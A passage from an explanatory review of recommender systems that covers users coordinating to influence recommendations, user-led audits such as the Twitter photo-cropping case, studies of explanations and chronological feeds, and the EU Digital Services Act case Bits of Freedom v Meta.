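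Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list books. They trained a language model to pick which two of four new young-adult books a reader would want, and chose ten authors whom it usually passed over in favour of popular ones. They altered the data so that 80% of the readers of bestsellers also shelved one new book and at least one older book by these authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended Matthew Crow's book to one of the 15 test readers who had really shelved it, and afterwards to all 15. For K. A. Holt's book, the share of such readers rose from 58% to 96%. The model's overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

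No real campaign will recruit 80% of bestseller readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect that far fewer would be enough, because the improvement was so large, but they did not test this. Each author also had only 10 to 26 test readers, who chose from four books rather than a whole catalogue.

*Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) examines welfare in the same kind of game. It adds up how much all users like what they are shown, and compares the total when everyone rates truthfully with the total when a collective inflates its ratings to benefit others. Under suitable conditions, the total is strictly higher when the collective inflates its ratings, and no individual loses. Anyone who cares even slightly about the minority then has a reason to rate untruthfully. This workshop paper used the same Goodreads data and a similar survey, so it doesn't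 count as independent support.

### Getting people to act together

The theories start with a collective that already exists. In practice, people can often enjoy the result without doing any of the work, a problem the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Hardt and colleagues include a simple version. Joining is worthwhile for a self-interested person only if

success > cost of joining ÷ (1 − share of the benefit that non-members get)

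If the burden of joining is 0.1 and non-members get 80% of the benefit, joining is worthwhile for a self-interested person only once the collective's success exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that point the collective sustains itself, but the first members lose by joining. People who act for others' sake, as many did in the blackout, do not make this calculation, but they may not keep participating for long.

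Pop music fans coordinate through a hierarchy. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spent two years observing 43 leading fans, who each managed one of 12 Chinese fan clubs with over 100,000 followers. The leaders work out how a service ranks things and give instructions. Ordinary fans, who are more devoted and more willing to take orders than members of most protest movements, carry out these instructions every day, in actions that can involve millions of people.

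Members can also carry out a plan badly. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that such errors weaken a collective, and that organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a larger one.

Groups may also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each planting a different character to get a different label. Either group alone succeeded nearly every time, but when both acted, their success rate could fall to about 25%. The model's software read the two characters as the same one, which neither group could easily have foreseen.

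Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to the highest or lowest score. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. Two groups that were both promoting films helped each other, while a group promoting films and a group demoting them hindered each other, even when their tastes were as different as possible. Each group targeted the films it rated highest, so the groups may have shared some targets.

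### How companies respond, and who else can do this

A company can change its system once it notices a campaign. In December 2020 Weibo, a Chinese social network, created a separate trending list for entertainment because fans kept pushing celebrities above public news, according to Xiao and colleagues. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had been using to raise their idols in its charts. Both companies were protecting public rankings, where a coordinated push is easy to see. A campaign spread across many personal feeds would probably be harder to spot.

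Defending a recommender against collectives can also make its recommendations worse. In both the résumé and playlist experiments, collectives had less influence on models trained for a shorter time, but such models also learn less from everyone else. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collectives.

The hardest objection is that these methods work for anyone. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that a famous artist could use their strategy to become even more dominant, and that one person with many playlists could use it alone. Businesses already buy fake reviews to promote their products. In 2018, activists upvoted posts on Reddit until Google's image search connected the word "idiot" with Donald Trump. Karan and colleagues object to calling everyone who does this an attacker, because that assumes the system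 was serving people well to begin with. But a recommender relies only on clicks, which look the same whether people are helping a neglected author or a celebrity.

A campaign's effect on people outside it is a better guide than the clicks. The playlist study counts every recommendation of the song as a success, whether or not the listener wants it, while the Goodreads simulation counts a recommendation only if the reader had chosen that book in real life. A company could apply the Goodreads standard by checking whether people who took no part in a campaign like what it brings them. If the company can tell who took part, this check would distinguish campaigns that correct a gap in what the system has learned from those that fill other people's feeds with things they don't want.

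## What ordinary users can detect as auditors

Users can also investigate a system together without trying to change what it recommends. In an algorithm audit, someone gives a system many inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs. Experts designed the audits of YouTube and TikTok described earlier. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title as the term for cases where people detect, question and try to understand a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use.

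Shen and colleagues describe four phases of a user-led audit. Someone notices something odd, usually by accident, and then tells other people. Together they form hypotheses about the cause, test them and compare results. If the audit succeeds, publicity, legal action or a decision by the company leads to a change. Real audits can skip a phase or stop early. The researchers found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so their list omits audits that nobody noticed and can't show how often audits succeed.

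### Twitter's cropped photos

The best-documented case concerns how Twitter displayed pictures in the feed, not how it ranked posts. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted a screenshot to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. The screenshot showed the colleague beside Madland, who has lighter skin. Twitter cropped wide and tall pictures to fit the feed, and its preview showed only Madland. When Madland flipped the picture, the preview still left out the colleague.

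Other users began running tests. Tony Arcieri put photos of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a very tall picture, separated by white space, so the preview could show only one face. It showed McConnell whichever man was on top. Someone suggested McConnell's red tie was the reason, but the preview still showed him when the two men swapped ties. People also tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. Two days after Arcieri's post, PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reported that the post had more than 76,000 retweets.

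Changing the order and the ties was sound experimental practice because each change ruled out another explanation. Repeating the test with the same two photos, as many users did, added almost nothing. The algorithm scored every part of a picture by how likely people were to look there first, then cropped around the highest-scoring point. It therefore cropped the same picture the same way every time, so a thousand uploads of McConnell and Obama tested only one pair of faces.

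In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), Twitter said that it had tested the system for bias before using it. It had run 200 trials for each pair of groups, each with two faces combined in one picture, and found no racial or gender bias. Some outsiders found none either. The researcher Vinay Prabhu posted 92 pictures, each pairing a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned face, and Gizmodo reported that the preview chose the Black face in 52 of them. In January 2021 Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, three students in Bern, tested 30 pairs of computer-generated faces and reported an exact tie in *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*.

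Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran a much larger test. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) drew 10,000 random pairs from a collection of celebrity photos for each combination of groups. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, later tested 500 pictures per combination in the tall format that Arcieri had used.

| Test | Pictures per comparison | Result | Margin of error if there were no bias |
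|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, before release | 200 | No bias found | ±7 points |
| Prabhu, September 2020 | 92 | Black face chosen in 57% | ±10 points |
| Hug and colleagues, January 2021 | 30 | 14 lighter, 14 darker, 2 inconsistent | ±19 points |
| Yee and colleagues, 2021 | 10,000 | White face chosen in about 54% | ±1 point |
| Prabhu and colleagues, tall format | 500 | White woman chosen over Black woman in 82%, white man over Black man in 59% | ±4 points |

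The margins explain why the small tests found nothing. If the true figure was 54%, a test with 200 pictures would have detected the bias only about one time in five. Twitter would have needed roughly 1,200 pictures per comparison for an 80% chance of detecting it. The students' tie was equally compatible with Twitter having repaired the system or left it unchanged, so their title overstates their result, though they say the experiment was small.

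In the outside audit's tall pictures, the algorithm chose the white woman over the Black woman 82% of the time, against about 57% in Twitter's own test. Sample size doesn't explain this difference, and no single number describes how biased the system was. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing a picture's proportions, lighting or background could completely change the outcome. In Prabhu's first test, which used faces from the same database as the outside audit, the algorithm slightly favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues also found that the preference for white men over Black men reversed when the algorithm scored each photo separately.

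The users were therefore right that the algorithm treated faces differently and, for the kind of picture they were posting, right about which faces it favoured. But they couldn't judge from a few striking examples how large the effect was in ordinary photos. Some users had also reported that the algorithm favoured men over women. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the opposite result from the large test, a difference of 8 points in favour of women.

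Users also complained that Twitter's previews of women showed their bodies and cut off their heads. Twitter's researchers checked 100 photos of each sex and found that about three in every hundred crops missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, the kind of photo users had complained about. Twitter's algorithm cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body, often because a sponsor's logo behind the woman received the highest score. The two teams agree about the cause, but their estimates of how common the problem was differ because they looked at different photos, and users had pointed to the kind in which it occurred. The second test included no men, so it can't show that women fared worse than men in front of the same logos.

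Twitter concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people". Yee and colleagues had recommended giving up this kind of automatic cropping even if the rates could be made equal, because people would still not choose how they appear. In March 2021 Twitter began testing full-size display of photos of standard proportions on phones, and by May it had extended this to everyone and added an accurate preview for the person posting. The change did not cover very tall pictures like Arcieri's.

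### A suspicion confirmed and one that was not

Hotel guests using Booking.com noticed that the site scored their bad reviews higher than they intended. They gave the lowest mark in every category, expecting a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Some tried other combinations of marks to get a lower total. The site gave them no way to talk to one another, so they described the problem in their hotel reviews. A researcher who had noticed the problem as a customer then confirmed it with a formal audit. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves.

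From about 2011, many small business owners reported that their good reviews on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, had disappeared from view after they refused to buy advertising from a Yelp salesperson. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums and proposed other explanations, such as that Yelp's filter distrusted reviewers who had no profile picture and few friends. Many lawsuits followed, and none succeeded. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of scientific evidence.

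The business owners on Yelp far outnumbered the hotel guests and had much more at stake, but their question was harder to answer. A guest who gives the lowest marks and sees a total of 2.5 has shown that the minimum isn't 0. Yelp's filter constantly hides reviews of all sorts of businesses, so some owners will lose good reviews soon after a sales call even if the two are unrelated. To show a connection, the owners would have had to compare businesses that refused to advertise with similar ones that bought advertising or never got a call. Owners who had refused and lost nothing also had little reason to visit a forum about it.

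Shen and colleagues distinguish instance-based auditing, in which one example is enough to show a problem, from comparison-based auditing, which requires comparing many. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends "gorillas", a single instance was enough, because nobody thought the label was ever acceptable. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement about arrest records, it could have been chance. She had to search for many names to show that these advertisements appeared more often with names associated with Black people. Everyday users are well placed to find the first kind of problem. They can also notice the second, but will often need help to prove it.

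### Why shadowbans are so hard to prove

A user who suspects a shadowban has to compare how a post performed with how it would have performed without one, which nobody can observe. Friends can check whether the post has disappeared from search or from the user's page, but they can't learn much from its absence in their feeds, because a recommender leaves out most posts anyway.

Shen and colleagues write that users of TikTok, one of their cases, "found" that its main feed suppresses videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. "Found" is too strong if the claim rests only on users' experience. The interviews behind the Identity Strainer Theory recorded what 15 people believed and did not measure the reach of their videos.

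TikTok's denial that it uses shadowbans can be true even if some authors' reach has fallen, because users may use the word for something a company may call ranking. Under a formula like X's, an author whom viewers are expected to block or mark "not interested" will reach fewer people, although no employee has decided to restrict the account and nobody has sent a notice.

Even when both sides agree on what to look for, the numbers are against a single user. Suppose that an author's posts reach 1,000 people on average, and that reach varies from post to post by as much as its average, so the standard deviation is also 1,000. The author compares *n* posts from before a suspected shadowban with *n* posts from after it. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the two averages would typically stray by chance, is approximately

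standard error = average reach × √(2/*n*)

A real cut of 20% would lower the average by 200. As a rule of thumb, a difference must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Posts on each side | Standard error, as a share of average reach | Size of a 20% cut, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 400 | 7% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 4.5 |

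With 20 posts on each side, a 20% cut can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, and only a fall of more than about 63% would stand out. With 1,000 posts on each side, the 20% cut is clear. Someone who posts once a day would need more than a year on each side to reach 400 posts, and the service would probably change its ranking in the meantime. If a few posts do extremely well and most do badly, the variation will be larger. A standard deviation of three times the average would require nine times as many posts.

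Fifty authors with 20 posts each could pool their records to get a sample of 1,000 posts. They would have to decide who is in the group before looking at the results, because people join such a group when their reach has just fallen, and some of those falls will be due to chance. They would also need to compare themselves with similar authors who don't suspect a shadowban, in case reach has fallen for everyone.

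The company's records could settle many of these cases without statistics. Authors can now look for a label in the file that X provides instead of inferring one from falling numbers. If they find none, they still have to trust that the file is complete, and it doesn't show whether they lost reach through the ordinary predictions.

### Tools that pool what people notice

Researchers have built tools to help users with the hardest parts of an audit. The Privacy Auditing Sandbox, described in *Why am I seeing this* (2024), lets web users test how their personal attributes affect what sites recommend to them, which gives them a comparison they can't get from looking at a single feed.

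In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) identify the amount of work as the obstacle, since an auditor would have to judge thousands of a system's outputs to say where it goes wrong in general. They studied Perspective API, software that publishers such as the *New York Times* use to moderate discussions by rating how toxic comments are. With their tool, IndieLabel, a person rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. Much as a recommender would, the tool then predicts how that person would rate all the others, using ratings that many different people had given when Perspective was trained.

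The person then picks a topic and sees where Perspective disagrees with the ratings predicted for them. They look through examples, choose the ones that support their case, and write a report for the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

Seventeen people without technical training audited the toxicity classifier Perspective. They found problems that expert audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate, and it flagged slurs that the groups they once insulted now use for themselves. Someone outside such a group might not know that a word's meaning has changed, or might not think to test it. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was meant as an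 insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. A developer can't satisfy both groups with one threshold, but can take the disagreement into account when choosing it.

With seventeen participants, the study shows that such audits are possible but not how reliable they are. The tool also needs a large set of comments and individual people's ratings of them. Lam suggests the same method could work for a feed-ranking algorithm, which would require comparable data from the company or from users.

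In data donation, people give researchers records of what a service has shown them. The earlier study of personalization on TikTok relied on such donations, and Mozilla's volunteers did something similar. Greenfield, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What's Political on TikTok?*, also asked people to judge what they saw. In the summer of 2023, 366 American adults scrolled through their own TikTok feeds in a browser. For at least 40 videos per person, an extension asked whether the video was political and why. The researchers collected 15,154 judgements of 11,312 different videos.

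Participants in Greenfield and colleagues' study judged an average of 16.85% of their TikTok feeds to be political. Earlier studies of Facebook, which used automatic classifiers and narrower definitions, found that political news made up 3.9% of the feed and civic content 6.9%. TikTok may show more politics, but at least part of the difference is that people count things as political that researchers leave out. When Greenfield and colleagues checked the videos participants called political against a list of accounts belonging to American politicians, candidates and campaigns, they found only one match. An expert who measured politics on TikTok by following politicians would have missed nearly all the videos these users considered political, such as those about race, policing or the rights of gay and transgender people.

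Participants in the study also often disagreed about which videos were political. For 78% of the 1,825 videos that more than one participant saw, all the viewers agreed on whether the video was political. But most of that agreement was about videos that nobody considered political. Of the 534 videos that at least one viewer called political, all the viewers agreed on only 135, or about a quarter. Participants' reasons differed too. The researchers examined political videos seen by more than one participant, and for 68% of them, agreement on the reasons fell below the researchers' threshold, though that threshold was demanding.

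Greenfield and colleagues compared 766 explanations with the videos and found only one that didn't fit, so this disagreement doesn't mean that people were careless. But it makes one person's report of a "political" feed hard to compare with another's. The sample left out teenagers and was not representative of TikTok's users. The study also can't show whether TikTok pushes political videos on people, because it recorded what appeared and not what the system could have shown instead. Younger participants reported more politics in their feeds than older ones, which could be due to the recommendations or to a broader idea of politics.

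Researchers have more recently turned to generative AI, systems that produce text or images. Deng and colleagues (2025) interviewed and worked with both users and AI practitioners before building WeAudit, which guides users through an audit and is meant to produce reports that developers can act on. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes auditing tools designed with educators in Hawai‘i, on the reasoning that general tools overlook the harms particular communities experience. *MonitrLLM* (2026) lets communities evaluate language models, the AI behind chatbots, from their everyday use. It records what people were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. Feed audits seldom record either, although whether a recommendation was bad can depend on the person's purpose.

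### What makes a company respond

Companies have their own reasons to listen to users. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. After its release, users pointed out that it called mosques and synagogues "churches", which the team had not thought to check. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that practitioners involve users in such tests to understand how users experience a problem, to overcome their own blind spots, and to gather evidence that helps them argue for fairness work inside their companies. A user's complaint may therefore succeed partly because an employee was already looking for support.

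Publicity seems to help user-led audits get a response. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 17,984 tweets about four such audits, including the cropping case and complaints that Apple's credit card gave men higher limits than their wives. They sorted the tweets by function: proposing hypotheses, collecting evidence, adding context, spreading the word, and expressing anger. They conclude that spreading the word and expressing anger seem especially important for getting a response. According to the researchers' summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most people in three of the four cases contributed a single tweet, and a company or public authority still responded.

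In *Algorithmic folk theories of online harassment*, Lackey and Taylor (2023) interviewed 19 people who had been harassed online. Some similarly believed that a platform acts only when many people report the same thing. Victims with many contacts asked them to report the harassment too, and those without many contacts felt helpless.

But Li, Kingsley and colleagues chose four cases that had attracted wide attention, so they had no audits that drew little attention to compare them with. In the cases that Shen and colleagues describe, publicity and change did not consistently go together. Yelp's critics got years of publicity, but the filter didn't change, while Booking.com changed its scores after an audit that hardly anyone heard about. In January 2019, well before Madland's post, a Twitter user pointed out that a preview of four AI researchers cut off both women's heads and neither man's.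 Few people joined in, and little happened, although that user had about as many followers as Madland and the algorithm was the same. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter protests had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, but they leave the question open.

How easily a company can fix the problem probably matters too. Twitter could show whole photos and Booking.com could lower a minimum score without changing their core businesses. A company that earns its money from a ranked feed can't give up ranking as easily, and complaints about reach rarely have a fix as simple as no longer cropping photos.

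In 2021 Twitter tried to get more reports of this kind by publishing its cropping code and holding a competition to find further biases in it. Shen and colleagues warn that rewards might weaken the motives that already lead people to investigate. Users also need to keep checking after a company responds. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation service from assigning "he" and "she" to jobs by stereotype, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages.

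## Explanations, defaults and the legal right to another feed

A company could reduce users' guesswork about their feeds by explaining its recommender or letting them switch to a simpler feed. Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest services to do both. Neither measure is certain to help people get the feed they want. One of the most direct tests of explanation dates from 2012.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

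For *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) built an internet radio service called AuPair and gave it to 62 people aged 18 to 35, only one of whom knew any computer science. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair looked for similar artists in a library of about 36,000 songs. Listeners could rate a song, say what was wrong with it (too mellow, for example), tell the station to prefer or avoid certain words, and rule out categories such as songs from the 1980s.

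The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. Everyone got a 15-minute lesson on how to use the service, and one group got another 15 minutes on how it worked inside, including where its descriptions of artists came from, which features of the sound it could detect, and how it determined whether two artists were similar. Someone who understood this would know that a specific word like "Merseybeat" steers a station better than a broad one like "oldies". Participants then used AuPair as they liked until they returned on the fifth day.

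At the start and the end, participants answered six questions that asked them to choose one of four actions to reach a goal, such as getting more artists like the Beatles. This is closer to a test of steering than the prediction experiments described earlier. The group taught how AuPair worked scored significantly higher both right after the lesson and on the fifth day.

Using the service had much less effect on people's understanding, and neither group's average score changed significantly. But it raised the confidence that participants without the full lesson had in their own account of the system from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost level with the 5.3 of the group that had the lesson.

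But the lesson did not clearly make people more satisfied with their playlists. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though with 62 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Satisfaction was more closely related to how much a person's score had improved over the five days. People who improved more tended to be more satisfied and to think that adjusting the station had been more worth the effort, but both links were weak. Improvement accounted for about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort and 6% of the variation in satisfaction, and the link with satisfaction just missed statistical significance.

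Kulesza and colleagues conclude that better understanding helped people steer. The random assignment doesn't establish this, because the researchers controlled who received a lesson but not how much each person's understanding improved. People may have learned more because their station responded well, or keen listeners may have both learned more and enjoyed themselves more. The same doubt applies to a later study of a word-guessing game, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*. People who won more often with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately, but they may have learned what it could do by winning.

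Learning how AuPair worked may also have made people more confident about using unfamiliar software. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson, compared with 16 of the other 32. The paper reports a significant difference, but this comes from testing the 22 against an even split. Comparing the two groups with each other is fairer, and gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

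### What an explanation can cover

AuPair's lesson explained a whole system. A service can also explain a single recommendation, or show people what their last action changed. The messages in this table are invented:

| What the service explains | Example | What it helps a user decide |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | "You are seeing this because you watched two pottery videos" | Which past signal to correct |
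| The whole system | "We rank videos by how likely you are to like, share or finish them" | Which kinds of action to use |
| The effect of an action | "Since you pressed 'Not interested', wedding videos have fallen from ten a day to four" | Whether to press again or try something else |

An explanation of one recommendation is easy to read but has to leave out most of the calculation. If a score adds up dozens of predictions, "because you watched two pottery videos" gives only one influence among many, and deleting those videos from the user's history might not remove the recommendation.

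Explanations of a whole system can fail by including too much, as when people predicted apartment prices worse after seeing all eight of a model's weights. AuPair's lesson probably avoided this because the researchers went through every action a listener could take and described how the system would respond. Outsiders can learn far more about ranking from X's published weights, but the weights don't connect it in this way to what a reader can do. AuPair also had unusually good controls. After an equally good lesson about TikTok, people could still do little more than swipe or press a button.

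Showing the effect of an action would help people who press a button and can't tell whether anything happened. To separate the button's effect from other changes, a service could rank the same candidates twice, with and without the press, and show the difference. (FeedVis, the tool that revealed Facebook's filter, showed people what was missing but not what their own likes had done.)

Companies already collect similar figures for their own use. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an experiment in which Instagram engineers counted how many of the interests people had suppressed still turned up in their recommended videos. They used the count to compare Instagram's existing filter with a version that also demoted similar videos. The same count could help users who have suppressed an interest. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that explaining a system while people use it might help more than a lesson beforehand,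 but they did not test this.

### Who uses the other feed

People can sometimes switch to a non-profiled feed instead of learning to steer a recommender. The service orders this kind of feed without using a profile of the person. The usual example is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.

On X in 2023, users could choose between the ranked For You feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed called Following. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked active users in the United States which one they used, and 24% said the chronological feed. These users were slightly older, more often had a college education (63% against 56%), visited X more often and used it more for news. The share is probably higher than on social media in general, because the survey left out people who rarely used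 X, and X's users had complained loudly when the company first planned to abandon chronological order.

Figures for Europe are harder to find. Fabbri notes in *Ineffective by design* (2026) that in August 2025 the European Commission, the main enforcer of the EU's rules for large platforms, was looking for outside experts to tell it how often people switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling.

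The simplest reason for staying with the ranked feed is that it takes no action. Some people also see little to gain from switching. Li and colleagues interviewed users of Chinese services, who were less likely to open the page showing only followed accounts because posts from those accounts already appeared in their main feed. People who do switch may find the other feed dull, as did the three who turned off personalization on Xiaohongshu and later turned it back on.

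Some users don't want to be in control while they scroll. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) had 20 people in their twenties use four versions of TikTok with their own accounts. The first was ordinary TikTok. The second waited for a tap before playing each video, the third stopped the feed after a fixed number of videos until the person chose to load more, and the fourth did both.

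Having to tap to start each video raised people's average rating of their own control from 4.56 to 5.25. The pause raised it only to 4.75, not a significant change, yet participants preferred the pause. One said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along" and would find it frustrating to start every video. The study was small and did not change which videos appeared. But if people reject one extra tap per video because it spoils the experience, many will probably also reject a feed that makes them find their own accounts to follow.

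### What happens when people switch

Because only certain people choose a chronological feed, some experiments assign people to one. The largest early test took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, working with Meta, moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on both services. They saw more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil material on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

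Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 people to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Since some had started on each feed, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off. A browser extension also collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed:

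| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on the middle (median) post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
| Posts from news organisations | 27% | 11% |
| Posts from political activists | 22% | 27% |
| Political posts | 47% | 50% |
| Conservative posts | 15% | 17% |

People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more than those who stayed. They also became more conservative on several questions. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime (by 0.11 standard deviations), were more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump (0.08), and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine (0.12). Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

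People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not show the opposite effect. Their political views did not change significantly, and the drop in their use of X was not statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues think the list of followed accounts explains much of this. People who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the ranking would still affect what people saw after they switched back. The researchers compared chronological feeds and found that conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the summer with the ranked feed than for those who had not.

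This part of the evidence is more limited than the rest. The analysis of new follows uses data from 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. They had chosen that feed themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that they may therefore react to a ranked feed differently from people who never left the ranked feed. About 15% of participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller.

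In the two experiments, the chronological feed contained more political material than the ranked one on Facebook and Instagram but slightly less on X. The effect of switching depends on which accounts a person follows and on what the ranking had been adding or removing. People who switch to avoid politics could therefore see more of it.

Neither experiment shows whether people would keep a chronological feed if they could leave it. Gauthier and colleagues had to pay and remind participants to stay on the feed they had been given.

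### What the Digital Services Act requires

Two articles of the EU's Digital Services Act deal directly with recommenders. Article 27, which applies to online platforms in general, requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters its recommender uses and any options people have to change them. The platform must also say which criteria matter most and why. If it offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users choose and change their preferred one at any time, through a control they can reach directly and easily from the part of the service where the ordering happens.

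Article 27 doesn't require a platform to have more than one option. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer for each recommender at least one option that does not use profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that recommenders also select advertisements, and concludes that people should be able to turn off profiling for ads too.

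Article 27 requires a service to explain its system as a whole, in a document that few people read. Users can learn from it that comments count, but not why a particular video appeared or what pressing a button did. Article 38 does not give anyone a right to a chronological feed specifically. A service could comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

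The law lets people choose their preferred option but doesn't explicitly set how long the choice lasts. Facebook and Instagram offered a non-profiled feed, but switched users back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app, and sometimes when they visited another section. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta and asked for an urgent ruling before the Dutch elections on 29 October.

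The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta was breaking Articles 27 and 38. In reasoning that Fabbri quotes at length, the court said that selecting the non-profiled feed takes a deliberate action, so moving to another part of the app can't plausibly mean that the user has changed their mind. It also said that making people choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

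The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices when they moved around the services or closed and reopened them. Meta also had to make the non-profiled option easy to reach where it had not been, including on Facebook's home page and in the Reels video sections. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that any order should end with the elections, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri reads this as a sign that Meta never meant to comply. Lawyers often make inconsistent arguments, so this isn't strong evidence of intent, though accepting both would have meant that the order ended before Meta made the changes. The day before the elections, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until 31 December, so voters did not get the feed in time. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after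 the ruling.

On appeal, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in a full trial. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

Bits of Freedom lost on another point that affects how many people use the non-profiled feed. On the iPhone version of Instagram, people reach that feed through a small downward arrow beside "For you", which the group said was too obscure. The court thought it plausible enough that users would recognise a common symbol for a menu, but cited no test of whether they do. Many YouTube users had not known about "Not interested", which is also in a menu, so the court's assumption deserved checking.

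Bits of Freedom also complained that choosing the non-profiled feed took away essential functions of the app, but the judges did not decide this because the organisation had not attached a claim to it. A company may therefore still be able to discourage people from using that feed by making it worse.

Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing, with help from users and experts, to check whether Meta was following the court's orders. At least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others had the new one. Meta also often tests different versions on different groups, so when testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a fault or a failure to comply. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta seemed to be following all the orders.

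Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The changes apply only in the Netherlands, although the Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that the court had interpreted existing EU rules rather than set a stricter national rule. Meta says the European Commission and other European-level regulators should decide such questions. According to Fabbri, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of how easy and lasting the choice must be as of July 2026.

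### What the Commission has pursued instead

The Commission has concentrated on the ranked feeds themselves. In July 2026 it reached preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over what it calls addictive design. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations.

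In November the European Commission turned to TikTok. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which a person who watches distressing videos gets more and more of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that TikTok treats repeated viewing of, for example, weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest. The Commission found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed this risk nor done enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings, which are not final and could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

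The preliminary finding supports what young people with experience of eating disorders had told researchers about how such videos accumulate, but it doesn't necessarily support their belief that nothing can stop the videos.

These cases could also affect many more people than the Dutch one, because a change to the default feed also reaches people who would never use a right to switch. But the company and the regulator then decide what a better feed is, and users have little say.

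### Choice without much control over content

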